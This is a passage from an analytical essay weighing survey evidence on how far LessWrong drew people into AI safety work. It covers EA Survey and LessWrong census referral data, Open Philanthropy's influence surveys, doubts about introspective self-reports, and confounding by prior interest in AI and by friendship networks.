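These thirteen people are few but informative, because their histories give some indication of what would have happened without the first source. Consider a woman who found LessWrong in 2012 and then found GiveWell in 2013 while looking for a good charity. Without LessWrong, she would still have met effective altruism a year later, and might well have heard about AI risk from the people she met there. In that case, LessWrong sped her up by about a year. But GiveWell's recommendations might instead have led her to fund malaria nets and look no further,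 in which case her career in AI safety did depend on LessWrong.

We also can't conclude that the other 94% had only one way in. Someone who finds one of these communities usually hears about the others through it, and then can't discover them independently. Suppose that each year a student has a 10% chance of coming across LessWrong and, separately, a 10% chance of coming across 80,000 Hours, and that anyone who finds LessWrong hears about 80,000 Hours there after a year. Of the students who find LessWrong first, only about one in ten will then find 80,000 Hours independently, and a survey would record independent discovery only for them. Yet without LessWrong, about half of the students would have found 80,000 Hours within seven years, and about two-thirds within ten.

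How people found a source is another hint about whether they would have found a different one. Of 92 people in the 2019 EA Survey who explained how they found 80,000 Hours, 23% had been searching for something like the careers that do the most good. For the 2024 survey, the analysts read 1,196 descriptions of first contact and judged that 31% involved active promotion, such as an advertisement or a student group. In another 24%, people came across something effective altruists had made, without any active promotion. The remaining 45% involved neither, as when a friend mentioned EA in conversation. People who go looking for a way to do good are the most obvious candidates for a selection effect, since they would probably have kept looking until they found something. The same goes for a teenager who searches online for a question about superintelligent machines and lands on LessWrong.

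### How readers reach LessWrong

LessWrong users have also surveyed one another, on and off, since 2009. Volunteers run this census, and one of its questions is "How did you find out about Less Wrong?"

The 2023 census had 558 participants. Of those who answered the question, 28.5% had come through HPMOR, 16.3% through Alexander's blog, and 11.1% through friends. The organiser wondered whether HPMOR led because of people who had joined while Yudkowsky was still writing it. Among those who had been in the community for five years or less, HPMOR's lead over the blog was smaller, at 21.5% to 18.5%. The 2024 census had 279 participants, with 21.9% coming through HPMOR and 17.3% through the blog. Only 42 of the respondents who answered had joined within the past year, nine of them through the blog and eight through HPMOR.

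A further census ran from December 2025 into January 2026, but by June 2026 LessWrong had listed no results from it.

HPMOR was still bringing in readers surprisingly long after Yudkowsky finished it in 2015. He published it under the pen name Less Wrong, which must have helped curious readers find the site. The novel also makes it harder to credit the website alone. In 2023 about 45% of respondents had come from either the novel or Alexander's blog, so they had met rationalist writing before they opened LessWrong.

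Some people went the other way, from EA sites to LessWrong. They made up 4.0% of the 2023 respondents and 6.6% of those who had joined within five years. A few of them may have been using LessWrong as a meeting place.

Census respondents are unusually devoted readers. In 2024, 41% said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 27% had written a post that made the front page, which the organiser attributed to the kind of person who takes the survey. With only 279 respondents out of at least thousands of active users, a modest difference in enthusiasm could change the percentages a lot. HPMOR fans, for example, might be fonder of the community than people who arrived from a search engine, and so more willing to complete a long questionnaire. The referral answers also don't show which of these readers went on to work in AI safety.

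### Hearing about EA and hearing about AI risk

The EA Survey has a similar limitation. It asks where people first heard about effective altruism, and many effective altruists don't work on AI. In the 2014 survey, where respondents could tick as many causes as they liked, 579 supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk.

This mismatch can understate LessWrong's part in someone's career. Suppose a student hears about EA from a TED talk on charity by the philosopher Peter Singer, and two years later reads about AI risk on LessWrong and changes her plans. In the survey, she is counted under the talk. If she instead reads about AI risk on LessWrong at sixteen and first hears the words "effective altruism" from a university group at nineteen, she is counted under the group. The mismatch can also overstate LessWrong's part. Someone who learned about EA there and gives his money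 to malaria charities is included in LessWrong's total, though he adds nothing to the AI safety field.

Even "first heard about EA" can mean different things. Sleegers and Moss report that 13 people named Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" as the article through which they first encountered EA, though Singer wrote it decades before the movement had a name. The analyst at Open Philanthropy counted only encounters with something that mentioned EA. If a reader was moved by the essay at seventeen and joined an EA group at twenty, their first contact would be at seventeen if the essay counts and at twenty if it doesn't. Anyone counting first encounters with AI risk has to make a similar decision about science fiction.

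For the question about LessWrong, it would be better to ask people entering the field where they first came across the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in what year. Training programmes such as BlueDot and MATS (which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors) could ask this on their application forms. Every applicant would have to answer, including those who didn't get a place, and they would answer before the programme could shape their memories. Because programmes take applications year after year, the answers would also give counts of newcomers from each source, rather than shares of everyone in the field at the time.

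Application forms would still have the advertising problem, because a programme that recruits on LessWrong will attract LessWrong readers, just as the survey links did. The form should therefore include a question about where the applicant heard of the programme, so that an analyst can see how the results change when people who came through LessWrong are excluded. Asking whether applicants also came across the ideas independently somewhere else, before or after, would fill the gap in the 2020 survey.

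## What AI safety workers say influenced them

People often hear about AI risk from one source and change their plans because of another. A student might read about it on LessWrong at sixteen but do nothing until a friend at university persuades her to apply for a summer fellowship. In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy asked people in and around the field what most influenced them to get involved. These surveys are the best direct evidence of what AI safety workers think influenced them, though both also include people who work on other catastrophic risks or on building the community.

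### The 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy asked advisers to suggest someone for the 2020 survey only if they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being magically barred from the field. It invited 242 people and offered each of them $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. Because 217 people (about 90%) replied, refusals can't have distorted the results much, but the choice of whom to invite could have. Some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about, and people outside the advisers' circles were unlikely to be invited.

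Open Philanthropy thought some of these careers would do far more good than others, so it gave each respondent a weight. Two people with a weight of 50 counted as much as one person with a weight of 100. One adviser weighted all 217 people based on short summaries of their careers and plans, others entered their own numbers where they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. Most people got less than 100, and a few got much more. People who had worked in the field longer tended to score higher because they had had more time to achieve things. The weights are guesses, but the main results changed little when the analysts dropped the lowest-weighted 30% or so of respondents.

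The survey measured influence in four ways, two of which began with an open question. Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, beyond what was normal for people of similar ability and background, and then picked the four most important. An item's "top factors" score is its share of all those picks. Its "mentions" score is the share of respondents who brought it up anywhere in their answers, however small its effect.

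The other two measures use a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. For "impact points", respondents said how each item had affected them. An item earned 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same amounts for hindering. If person *i* has weight *wᵢ* and gives an item a rating of *rᵢ*, the item's weighted score is the sum of *wᵢrᵢ* over all respondents. The analysts then expressed this score as a share of the total for all items. For "top influences", respondents chose the three items that had helped them most.

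Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the first post about the results, lists the items that did well on several measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the EA Global conferences), local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Rose put LessWrong in a "second tier" with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). These came near the top on some measures and much lower on others.

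LessWrong ranks where it does partly because Open Philanthropy asked people to credit the Sequences and Yudkowsky's other writing separately from the site. Someone who spent a year on LessWrong reading the Sequences should therefore have credited Yudkowsky. If exposure includes all rationalist writing, that writing as a whole belongs in the top group. A donor deciding whether to fund the forum will care more about LessWrong's own score, although some people would never have found the Sequences without the site.

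Rose thinks most of the influences that people reported date from 2015 to 2018. For most of that period LessWrong was less active, because the old site had declined and the relaunch hadn't happened yet. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who came in during the old site's peak, around 2012, or after the relaunch, when the forum grew busier than ever.

An item could also score well without bringing anyone into the field. Open Philanthropy asked what had increased people's positive impact, which includes getting better at work they were already doing. OpenAI, for example, reached the second tier by employing some of the respondents. LessWrong may have earned some of its points by giving established researchers somewhere to publish and get criticism, and none of the four measures separates that from bringing new people in.

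### With a list and without one

People's answers depended on whether they saw the list. An analyst at Open Philanthropy went through 50 of the 2020 respondents in detail and found that about 20% had contradicted themselves. They had named an organisation, a piece of writing or a forum among the top four factors in their lives, but when they chose from the list, they preferred something outside their top four.

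In the 2023 survey, LessWrong's result depends on how people were asked about their influences. In one part, the roughly 350 respondents went through a long list of possible influences and chose their top four. Habryka published those counts, rounded to the nearest five, in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. In another part, people named their top four without a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports those counts.

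| Influence | Chosen from the list | Named without a list (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 66 |
| University groups | 90 | 82 |
| EA Global conferences | 70 | 38 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 | 14 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 37 |
| LessWrong, apart from his writing | 40 | 12 |

Every count is higher with the list, as expected, because answers like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity" no longer took the place of items on it. But LessWrong's count more than tripled, while the count for Yudkowsky's writing rose by about a fifth and the count for university groups by only a tenth. Of the items in the table, only Open Philanthropy, which conducted the survey, gained more than LessWrong.

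A list of possible influences may remind people of things they had overlooked. Someone who has read a site every week for years may not think to mention it, but she will remember the phone call that led her to turn down a job in finance. A list may also lead people to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the item. Open Philanthropy raised both possibilities in 2020 and was by default more suspicious of the answers from the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second that year with the list and 13th or 15th without it, though some respondents may have credited it for funding the other items.

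Between 4% and about 11% of the 2023 respondents put LessWrong itself among their main influences, depending on the question. Adding Yudkowsky's writing and Lightcone's other projects brings the figure to between 11% and 16% without the list, and between 13% and 29% with it. The combined figures are ranges because one person could name several of the items. If the website had brought in a fifth of the people who entered the field in those years, we would expect more than 11% to have put it in their top four, unless many of its recruits had forgotten it or credited Yudkowsky instead. Rationalist writing as a whole could have reached a fifth, but only on the question with the list.

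### What a mention costs

Open Philanthropy divided what some organisations had spent by the weighted impact points they earned in 2020. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run summer programme for high school students, had the lowest cost at $9 per point. It was followed by the relaunched LessWrong at $46, 80,000 Hours at $88, the Centre for Effective Altruism with its EA Forum at $223, and CFAR at $273.

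These figures are costs per impact point, not per recruit. A "helped a lot" from someone with a weight of 50 comes to 500 points, so if the cost figures use the same scale, that one answer cost $23,000 at $46 per point. The figures also rely on impact points, which come from the list. They count no cost for SPARC's volunteers, or for people who write LessWrong's posts in their own time or while paid by another employer. The selection of organisations depended partly on whose budgets were easy to get. Habryka also removed one organisation that had done worse than LessWrong, because it asked to be removed.

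He made a rougher comparison himself for 2023, dividing each project's count from the list by its budget, which he called "an abuse of numbers". Lightcone, including LessWrong, had the most mentions per million dollars, at 6.8.

The table seems to use different numbers of years for different projects. The annual budgets Habryka gives imply that it covers about 3.2 years of spending for EA Global, 3.3 for 80,000 Hours, 3.5 for Lightcone and 3.6 for university groups, though he may have rounded the budgets. Here are the rates again with 3.25 years for every project (roughly the start of 2020 to early 2023), and then with the counts from people who saw no list.

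| Project | Annual budget | Habryka's rate | Rate over 3.25 years | Same, without the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone with LessWrong | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 80,000 Hours | $6 million | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| University groups | $5 million | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| EA Global conferences | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Using the same period for everyone slightly improves Lightcone's standing. Switching to the answers people gave without being shown a list lowers it much more. University groups then rank first, and Lightcone gets less than half as many mentions per dollar.

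Habryka left out Yudkowsky's writing because he didn't know what budget to give it, and left out building Lighthaven because it came too late to have influenced anyone in the survey. More importantly, his method assumes that spending between 2020 and early 2023 paid for the mentions. Someone who named LessWrong may have been thinking of posts from 2012, when other people ran the site. 80,000 Hours has old articles too, so it isn't clear whether the assumption favours LessWrong or 80,000 Hours.

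These figures are all averages, but a donor needs to know what an extra dollar would do. In a comment on the fundraiser, Rose guessed that LessWrong's returns diminish faster than those of many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of 3 to 10, because its users write most of the content. Rose called this "a very made-up number". Applying it would raise LessWrong's cost per point from $46 to between about $140 and $460, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours. Habryka argued in the same discussion that the site would probably die within three or four years if its developers worked at a much slower pace, as the old LessWrong did. If he's right, a large donor may be deciding whether the forum survives, and the average is then the better guide.

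### How far to trust the surveys

Both surveys asked people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already considered promising. Rose describes the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories. The respondents included very few people who had started towards this work and then turned away, and nobody whom the community had put off completely. Harms are therefore hard to see, although rationalist groups got more negative ratings than others.

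Respondents also knew that a major funder was running the survey, and in 2020 the funder could see who gave each answer. The 2023 sample came partly from organisations that recruit people into the field, which could have inflated the credit those organisations received. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges these problems and warns that the 2023 answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly.

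In the comment on *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Rose nevertheless treats the surveys as good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have greatly affected people's careers and work in AI safety. Rose argues that enough people named the site for the result not to depend on a few lucky cases, and that the result fits common sense because the two sites are the main public place online for detailed discussion of AI safety research. Rose had worked on several grants to Lightcone, but reported feeling no personal debt to the site and not recalling using it much while learning about AI safety.

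A larger sample reduces random error, but it won't correct the results if respondents tend to overrate LessWrong's influence. We would also expect the main forum for a subject to matter to people's work whether or not it recruited them. The surveys support Rose's claim fairly well, since it covers both careers and work. They support a gateway effect only if respondents know what they would have done without the site.

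### Do people know what moved them?

Psychologists have long doubted that people know the causes of their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

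Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain themselves, they mostly pick whatever cause seems plausible. In another experiment, participants read a portfolio about a woman and said which facts had affected how much they liked her. Their answers had little to do with what had really affected them (a correlation of −0.31), but nearly matched what outsiders guessed from a bare description of the facts (0.89). Participants were much more accurate about what had affected their judgments of her intelligence, but so were the outsiders, presumably because people largely agree on what makes someone seem intelligent. Critics have since faulted the experiment's statistics.

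Nisbett and Wilson thought people correctly identify what influenced them when the cause is easy to notice, plausible and without plausible rivals. LessWrong is a noticeable and plausible influence on someone who spent hundreds of hours there, but the same person may also have had a university group, a book and a persuasive friend. Rationalists often tell a story about a clever teenager who reads HPMOR, moves on to the Sequences and decides to work on AI, and people who know it may tell their own lives the same way. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time. They also thought people overlook small causes of large effects, so people may underrate the influence of a chance conversation at dinner.

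Newer research gives more support to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between films that differed in nine ways, then say how much each feature had counted. For homes, the average correlation between what people said and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For films it was 0.57. The choosers were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. But they were describing 100 similar decisions they had just made, whereas a career change happens once or twice in a lifetime, and the 2020 respondents were often looking back several years.

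*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection by arguing that the stocking study tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision, rather than testing their introspection. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help Open Philanthropy's surveys, which ask about causes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) argues that someone who says "I chose this response because it was helpful" may be accurately reporting how it seemed to them without knowing what made it seem that way. Similarly, an AI safety researcher could accurately report that the Sequences impressed her deeply and still be wrong that she would have become a lawyer without them.

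These surveys rely on people knowing what influenced them. Economists have come closer to testing that kind of knowledge by comparing what people believe a programme did for them with the results of randomised trials. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) made this comparison for three American employment programmes in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*. In two programmes, participants' ratings had essentially no relationship to the estimated effects. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, the ratings had a modest positive relationship to the effects, perhaps because of how the researchers worded the question.

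Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, however, that people in one of these programmes gave higher ratings if they had received more services, were doing better afterwards or had improved more since before the programme. If AI safety workers reason the same way, those who read LessWrong heavily and now have good jobs will give it a lot of credit, whether or not it led them into the field.

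McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed participants in a business plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. Winners overestimated how much winning had helped their firms survive and grow. But Jakiela and her co-authors, who studied cash grants and training for young people in Africa, found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about the effects on their choice of occupation. Going into AI safety work is a similar outcome, so this finding supports asking people whether LessWrong influenced them. However, a grant is a much more definite event than years of reading, and it's probably easier to imagine what would have happened without it.

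### Asking about life without LessWrong

Better question wording can remove some of the error. Before a US Senate election in 2017, a pollster asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2020) suggest in *Asking About Attitude Change* that these voters meant they supported him anyway. People asked how much something changed their view often report the view instead. Similarly, a fond reader asked how much LessWrong helped her may say how much she likes it.

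Graham and Coppock propose asking people for their present opinion, and then what they would have answered if they had never learned a particular piece of information. The difference is people's own estimate of the information's effect. When the researchers asked 4,034 Americans about Donald Trump's conduct towards Ukraine and his impeachment, 72% reported no change, and the average change was 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. In comparisons with randomised experiments, the two-question method was much less biased than the usual question, but people still sometimes misjudged what they would have thought.

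Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey partly addressed what people would have done without LessWrong. Open Philanthropy asked respondents to compare themselves with peers, such as siblings or classmates, who started out in similar circumstances. But if a reader was fascinated by computers and her brother never was, comparing them can't show what she would have done. Respondents were also told that a later question would ask whether something else would have had a similar impact. That question is much closer to what we want to know, but none of the four measures uses the answers.

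A question for someone who now works in AI safety could read as follows:

> If you had never come across LessWrong, but HPMOR, other blogs, courses and EA groups had existed as usual, what is the percentage chance that you would be working on AI safety today? If you would be, in what year would you probably have started?

Researchers could use the percentage to estimate the gateway effect and the year to estimate acceleration. If 40 readers gave an average chance of 70% that they would be working in AI safety without LessWrong, they would be crediting the site with 12 careers. Researchers could then repeat the question with HPMOR and Alexander's blog removed as well, to find people for whom any one of the three would have been enough.

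These credits may not add up to the number of people recruited. Someone who needed both LessWrong and a fellowship would count as a full career for each, while someone for whom either would have been enough would count for neither. A funder who adds up the careers claimed by all its grantees could therefore count more recruits than the field has, or far too few.

The answers would still be guesses, but researchers could run a simple check based on Nisbett and Wilson's use of outsiders. They could give strangers a short outline of each respondent's history and ask the strangers the same question. If the strangers gave much the same percentages, the respondents would probably be relying on common assumptions about how people get into AI safety rather than on memories only they have.

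## Comparing readers with similar people who did not read

Suppose 40% of AI safety workers had read LessWrong before they started. That would suggest a link between reading the site and entering the field if only 2% of similar people outside the field had read it, but not if 40% of them had. We can't tell which is true from Open Philanthropy's surveys, because nearly everyone who answered was already in the field or close to it. Researchers need a comparison group, made up either of people who resemble the entrants but took up other work or of people who resemble the readers but never found the site.

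### Two ways to build the comparison

One way is to do what epidemiologists call a case-control study, which starts from the outcome. The researcher lists people who entered AI safety work in certain years and finds, for each of them, someone who could easily have entered but didn't, such as a classmate on the same computer science course who was just as curious about AI. Both say whether they had read LessWrong by some date before the entrants started. If 40% of the entrants and 10% of the classmates had, the odds of having read it are 2 to 3 for entrants and 1 to 9 for classmates, a ratio of 6. Because few people enter AI safety work, readers would be roughly six times as likely to enter as similar non-readers.

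Differences in what people remember can bias this comparison. Someone who entered AI safety has told the story of her career many times and will recall the essay she read at seventeen, while a classmate who became a dentist may have forgotten reading it. Dated records, such as when someone opened an account, would help a little, but they would miss people who read without one. *2012 Survey Results* (2012) reports that 34% of respondents to that year's LessWrong census read the site without an account.

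The other way is to find readers and equally interested non-readers before any of them has a career, then follow both groups for perhaps ten years. This shows what share of each group enters the field, which a case-control study can't do by itself, and it doesn't rely on people remembering what they read long ago. But it is slow, and detecting an effect that accounts for a fifth of keen readers' entries into the field would take the 6,400 keen students calculated earlier.

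By the same calculation, a case-control study could detect that effect with about 1,050 entrants and 1,050 non-entrants, or with about 650 entrants if it recruited four non-entrants for each. Such a study would be much cheaper, but 80,000 Hours counted only about 1,100 full-time workers in the field. A researcher would have to persuade more than half of them to take part, and could still miss a smaller effect that a donor would care about.

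With either design, researchers should match the two groups only on traits people had before they could have found LessWrong. If the site led a student to join an EA group, comparing her only with other members of that group would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

### The people who applied and stayed at home

A sociological study of political recruitment includes a good example of a comparison group. In the summer of 1964, civil rights organisations brought volunteers, most of them white students from northern universities, to Mississippi for the dangerous work of registering Black voters and teaching in "Freedom Schools". Doug McAdam found the original application forms, and *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) compares 720 people who went with 239 accepted applicants who withdrew before the summer.

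McAdam found that the volunteers who went and the people who withdrew had much the same strong convictions about racial equality. If he had studied only those who went, he could easily have concluded that they went because of their convictions. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before and, above all, knew more of the other participants well. McAdam could measure those friendships because applicants had listed on their application forms the people who should be kept informed of their activities. They filled in the forms before anyone went or withdrew, so later events couldn't affect their answers.

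An AI safety fellowship could copy this design by comparing accepted applicants who take their places with those who decline. If both groups had read equally large amounts of LessWrong, but those who joined knew more people in the field, that would count against the essays having much effect on the decision to join. It wouldn't show whether the essays had led people to apply, because everyone in the comparison had already applied. Some applicants may also have declined for reasons unrelated to reading, such as a better-paid offer or a sick parent.

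### Who supports work on AI

The only published comparison for LessWrong itself comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, in which effective altruists could name only one place where they had first heard about EA. Replying to a reader's comment on the results, one of the analysts reported that 26% of those who supported work on AI and the long-term future had first heard about EA from LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. Supporters of work on poverty were less likely than respondents overall to have first heard about it there, but the difference was smaller.

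To turn this into a comparison between people who came from LessWrong and everyone else, take 100 supporters and 100 respondents. LessWrong supplied 26 of the supporters and 12 of the respondents, and other sources supplied 74 and 88. So

R = (26 ÷ 12) ÷ (74 ÷ 88) ≈ 2.6.

People who came from LessWrong were about 2.6 times as likely as the others to support these causes. The analyst didn't give the number of supporters. If 500 of 2,500 respondents were supporters, the margin of error would put the ratio between about 2.2 and 3.0, so the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

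Now assume that LessWrong caused all of it. If the people who came from LessWrong had supported AI work only as often as everyone else, there would have been about 10 of them among every 100 supporters instead of 26. The site would then account for the other 16, or 16% of the supporters:

26% × (R − 1) ÷ R ≈ 16%.

That is already less than the 26% one might credit to LessWrong based on first contact, because some people would have supported AI work however they arrived. It also measures people's opinions rather than their careers.

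The comparison could also understate the site's influence. Its "non-LessWrong" group includes people who came through Scott Alexander's blog and people who heard about EA from a friend and read LessWrong afterwards. About a fifth of respondents in those years said LessWrong was important in getting them involved, so at least 8% of the sample were probably influenced by the site but counted in the comparison group.

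### How strong would a confounder have to be?

The obvious rival explanation is prior interest in AI. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017), proposed a way to work out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association away. They call the result the E-value, and for a ratio R above 1 it is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

With R at 2.6, this gives about 4.6. A trait could explain the whole difference if it were 4.6 times as common among people who came from LessWrong as among the others, and also made people 4.6 times as likely to support AI work. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger, so a trait that only tripled the likelihood of support would have to be about 12 times as common in the LessWrong group.

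Ordinary traits such as gender don't come close to explaining why people who came from LessWrong are more likely to choose AI as the top cause. In the 2018 survey, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women chose it, and LessWrong's readers are overwhelmingly male. But if men made up 90% of those who came from LessWrong and two-thirds of everyone else, that difference would make the LessWrong group only about 1.2 times as likely as everyone else to choose AI.

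Prior interest in AI is a much better candidate. But the minimum of 4.6 is enough only if everyone who came from LessWrong already had that interest. The table gives more realistic hypothetical cases, in which 10% of people from other sources were already interested in AI.

| Already interested, among those from LessWrong | Effect of that interest on supporting AI work | Ratio left for LessWrong | Share of supporters due to LessWrong |
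|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no confounding) | any | 2.6 | 16% |
| 30% | 5 times as likely | 1.6 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 times as likely | 1.2 | 4% |
| 50% | 7.5 times as likely | 1.0 | none |

The last row is plausible. If a fifth of all respondents supported AI work, that row would mean that about three-quarters of the people with a prior interest supported it, compared with a tenth of the rest. It would not be surprising if most people who were fascinated by thinking machines before they heard of EA later favoured its work on AI. Such people could well make up half the readers of a site founded by an AI theorist, where more than a third of the 2012 respondents worked in or studied computing. I think prior interest could explain most of the difference and possibly all of it, but nobody has measured it, so the second row is plausible too.

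An analyst has to measure people's interest in AI as it was before they found LessWrong. Someone might read about AI on the site for two years, hear about EA there, and then join the movement with a strong interest in AI that the site may have caused. An analyst who asked only what people cared about before joining EA would treat any such effect of LessWrong as a confounder and subtract it from the estimate.

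The survey team adjusted for the traits it had data on using a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of each trait while holding the others fixed. Among people with similar demographics, diets and routes into EA, members of LessWrong were still more likely to choose AI as the top cause. The model explained little of the variation in people's choices and did not include early interest in AI. It also held membership of other EA groups fixed, which could hide some of LessWrong's effect if the site had led people to those groups.

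In the same survey, about a third of respondents said that EA had changed their career path, and slightly more expected that it would. More than half of the people from each source had changed their plans or expected to, and the differences between sources were small. LessWrong's recruits therefore differed from others in the cause they favoured but little in their readiness to change careers. We would expect this if the site influenced which problem people work on more than whether they act at all. However, the career question covered changes towards any cause, and people who had joined recently had had less time to make one.

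### People who never joined

Everyone who answered the EA Survey had joined the movement or felt close enough to it to respond. This selection alone can create a difference between sources, even if no source changes anyone's views.

Differences in who joins EA could produce a ratio close to the one in the 2018 survey, even if neither LessWrong nor other introductions to EA changed anyone's mind about AI. For example, 1,000 people might hear about EA on LessWrong and another 1,000 at a talk on charity, with 200 people in each group already worried about AI. On LessWrong, EA looks like a movement that takes AI seriously, so 20% of the worried people and 5% of the others join, which is 40 people of each kind. At the talk, EA looks like a movement against poverty, and 10% of both kinds join, which is 20 worried people and 80 others. A survey of the joiners would find that half of those from LessWrong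 support work on AI, compared with a fifth of those from the talk, a ratio of 2.5.

The bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose LessWrong doubles the number of worried readers from 200 to 400, but most of them go straight into AI research without calling themselves effective altruists. If only 4% of the worried readers join EA, compared with 10% of the others, the survey will include 16 worried people and 60 others from LessWrong. About 21% of the site's recruits will then support AI work, hardly more than the 20% from the talk, so a very large effect will barely show in the survey. More people now come to AI safety without joining EA first, so this bias has probably grown since 2018.

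People also leave EA, and Rethink Priorities warns that the rate at which they leave may depend on where they first heard about it. If LessWrong readers who cared about malaria left sooner than those who cared about AI, the level of interest in AI among the remaining readers would overstate the site's influence.

A better sample would start with everyone who came across a source, including those who read two essays and stopped. Few organisations keep track of people who leave so early. LessWrong might come closest to getting such a sample, because it could invite a random sample of new users to take a short survey in their first week and contact the same people again years later, whether or not they still visited the site.

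### Do readers grow more worried?

If LessWrong persuades people that AI is dangerous, those who have read more of it should be more worried than those who have read little, and in 2011 they were. Of the 1,090 respondents to that year's census, 16.5% chose unfriendly AI (one with aims that conflict with ours) as the existential risk they feared most, slightly fewer than the 17.8% who chose an engineered pandemic. Under *2011 Survey Results* (2011), a reader posted an analysis of 822 of the answers. The reader measured how strongly people belonged to the community by combining the votes their posts had earned, how much of the Sequences they had read, and how long they had been around.

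People who scored higher on this measure were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest risk. They also thought it less likely that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people, and expected the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, to come sooner. All of these differences were too large to put down to chance, but the analysis gives only their direction, so the keenest readers may have been twice as likely as newcomers to name unfriendly AI, or only slightly more likely.

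Such patterns don't always last. In 2011 the more committed members also gave lower odds that doctors would ever revive people frozen after death. When the organiser tested again in 2012 whether beliefs varied with time in the community, that link had disappeared, but others remained, such as long-standing members' greater doubts about God. By then the share of all respondents who chose unfriendly AI had fallen to 13.5%.

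Worry seems to have risen later. New and old respondents together put the chance of getting to 2100 without such a catastrophe at an average of 68% in 2011, 71% in 2012 and 58% in 2023, although a confusing heading in the 2023 census may have led some people to answer the wrong way round. AI advanced a great deal between 2012 and 2023, and people who had never heard of LessWrong also grew more worried.

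The 2011 pattern could also arise without any persuasion if doubters are more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people join, 20 of whom fear AI most, and none of them ever changes their mind. Each year, 10% of the worried readers stop reading, along with 30% of the others. After five years, about 12 worried people and 13 others remain, so the share who fear AI most has risen from 20% to 47%. A census would then show much more worry among five-year members than among newcomers.

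The same is true of the Sequences, which run to hundreds of essays. Someone who finds the first twenty unconvincing is unlikely to read the rest, so the people who finish are those who liked what they read, and they may well have agreed with much of it from the start.

LessWrong had enough turnover for this to matter. The organiser of the 2012 census estimated that about 500 of its roughly 1,200 respondents had taken part the year before, so more than half of the 2011 respondents did not take it again. Departures were also uneven. About 75% of the people who had written for the main section of the site had taken the earlier census, compared with about 25% of those who only read. Respondents' ages also suggest turnover, since they averaged 27 from 2009 to 2014 and 28 in 2016, when a fixed group of readers would have grown seven years older. *2022 Survey Results* says that people probably find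 LessWrong and then age out of it.

Rethink Priorities met the same problem in the EA Survey. Respondents' average rating of AI risk as a cause rose from 2015 to 2020, and their rating of global poverty fell. People may have changed their minds, or those who cared most about poverty may have left while those who cared most about the long-term future joined.

Following the same people over time would show whether readers become more worried about AI, whether those who were less worried to begin with leave, or both. The LessWrong census has a question that sometimes lets the organiser match one person's answers across years, so this would be possible with enough matches. An analyst would then need to compare how worry changed over the same years among recent arrivals and among people who had already finished the Sequences, since news about AI reaches both groups. If the recent arrivals' worry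 grew faster, that would be decent evidence that the reading itself was persuading people.

### Friends who think alike

Many people got to know LessWrong through other people, and 27% of the 2012 respondents had been to a meetup. But its influence can't be traced through friendships just by checking whether people enter AI safety work soon after their friends do. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas, 2011) explains that observational data generally can't separate contagion, in which one friend's behaviour influences the other's, from homophily, the tendency of people to make friends with others like themselves.

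"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" starts with the question parents ask about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. You might jump because your friend inspired you. But you might have become friends because you both enjoy jumping off bridges, or you might both be on a bridge that is collapsing.

Their argument, roughly, assumes that people vary in some hidden trait, such as a taste for strange arguments about the future, that affects both whom they befriend and whether they later work on AI safety. Ann and Ben become friends through LessWrong, and Ann joins the field in 2020. Her decision suggests that she has a lot of the trait and, because friends tend to be alike, that Ben does too. He is therefore more likely than the average person to join in 2021, even if Ann has never mentioned her job to him.

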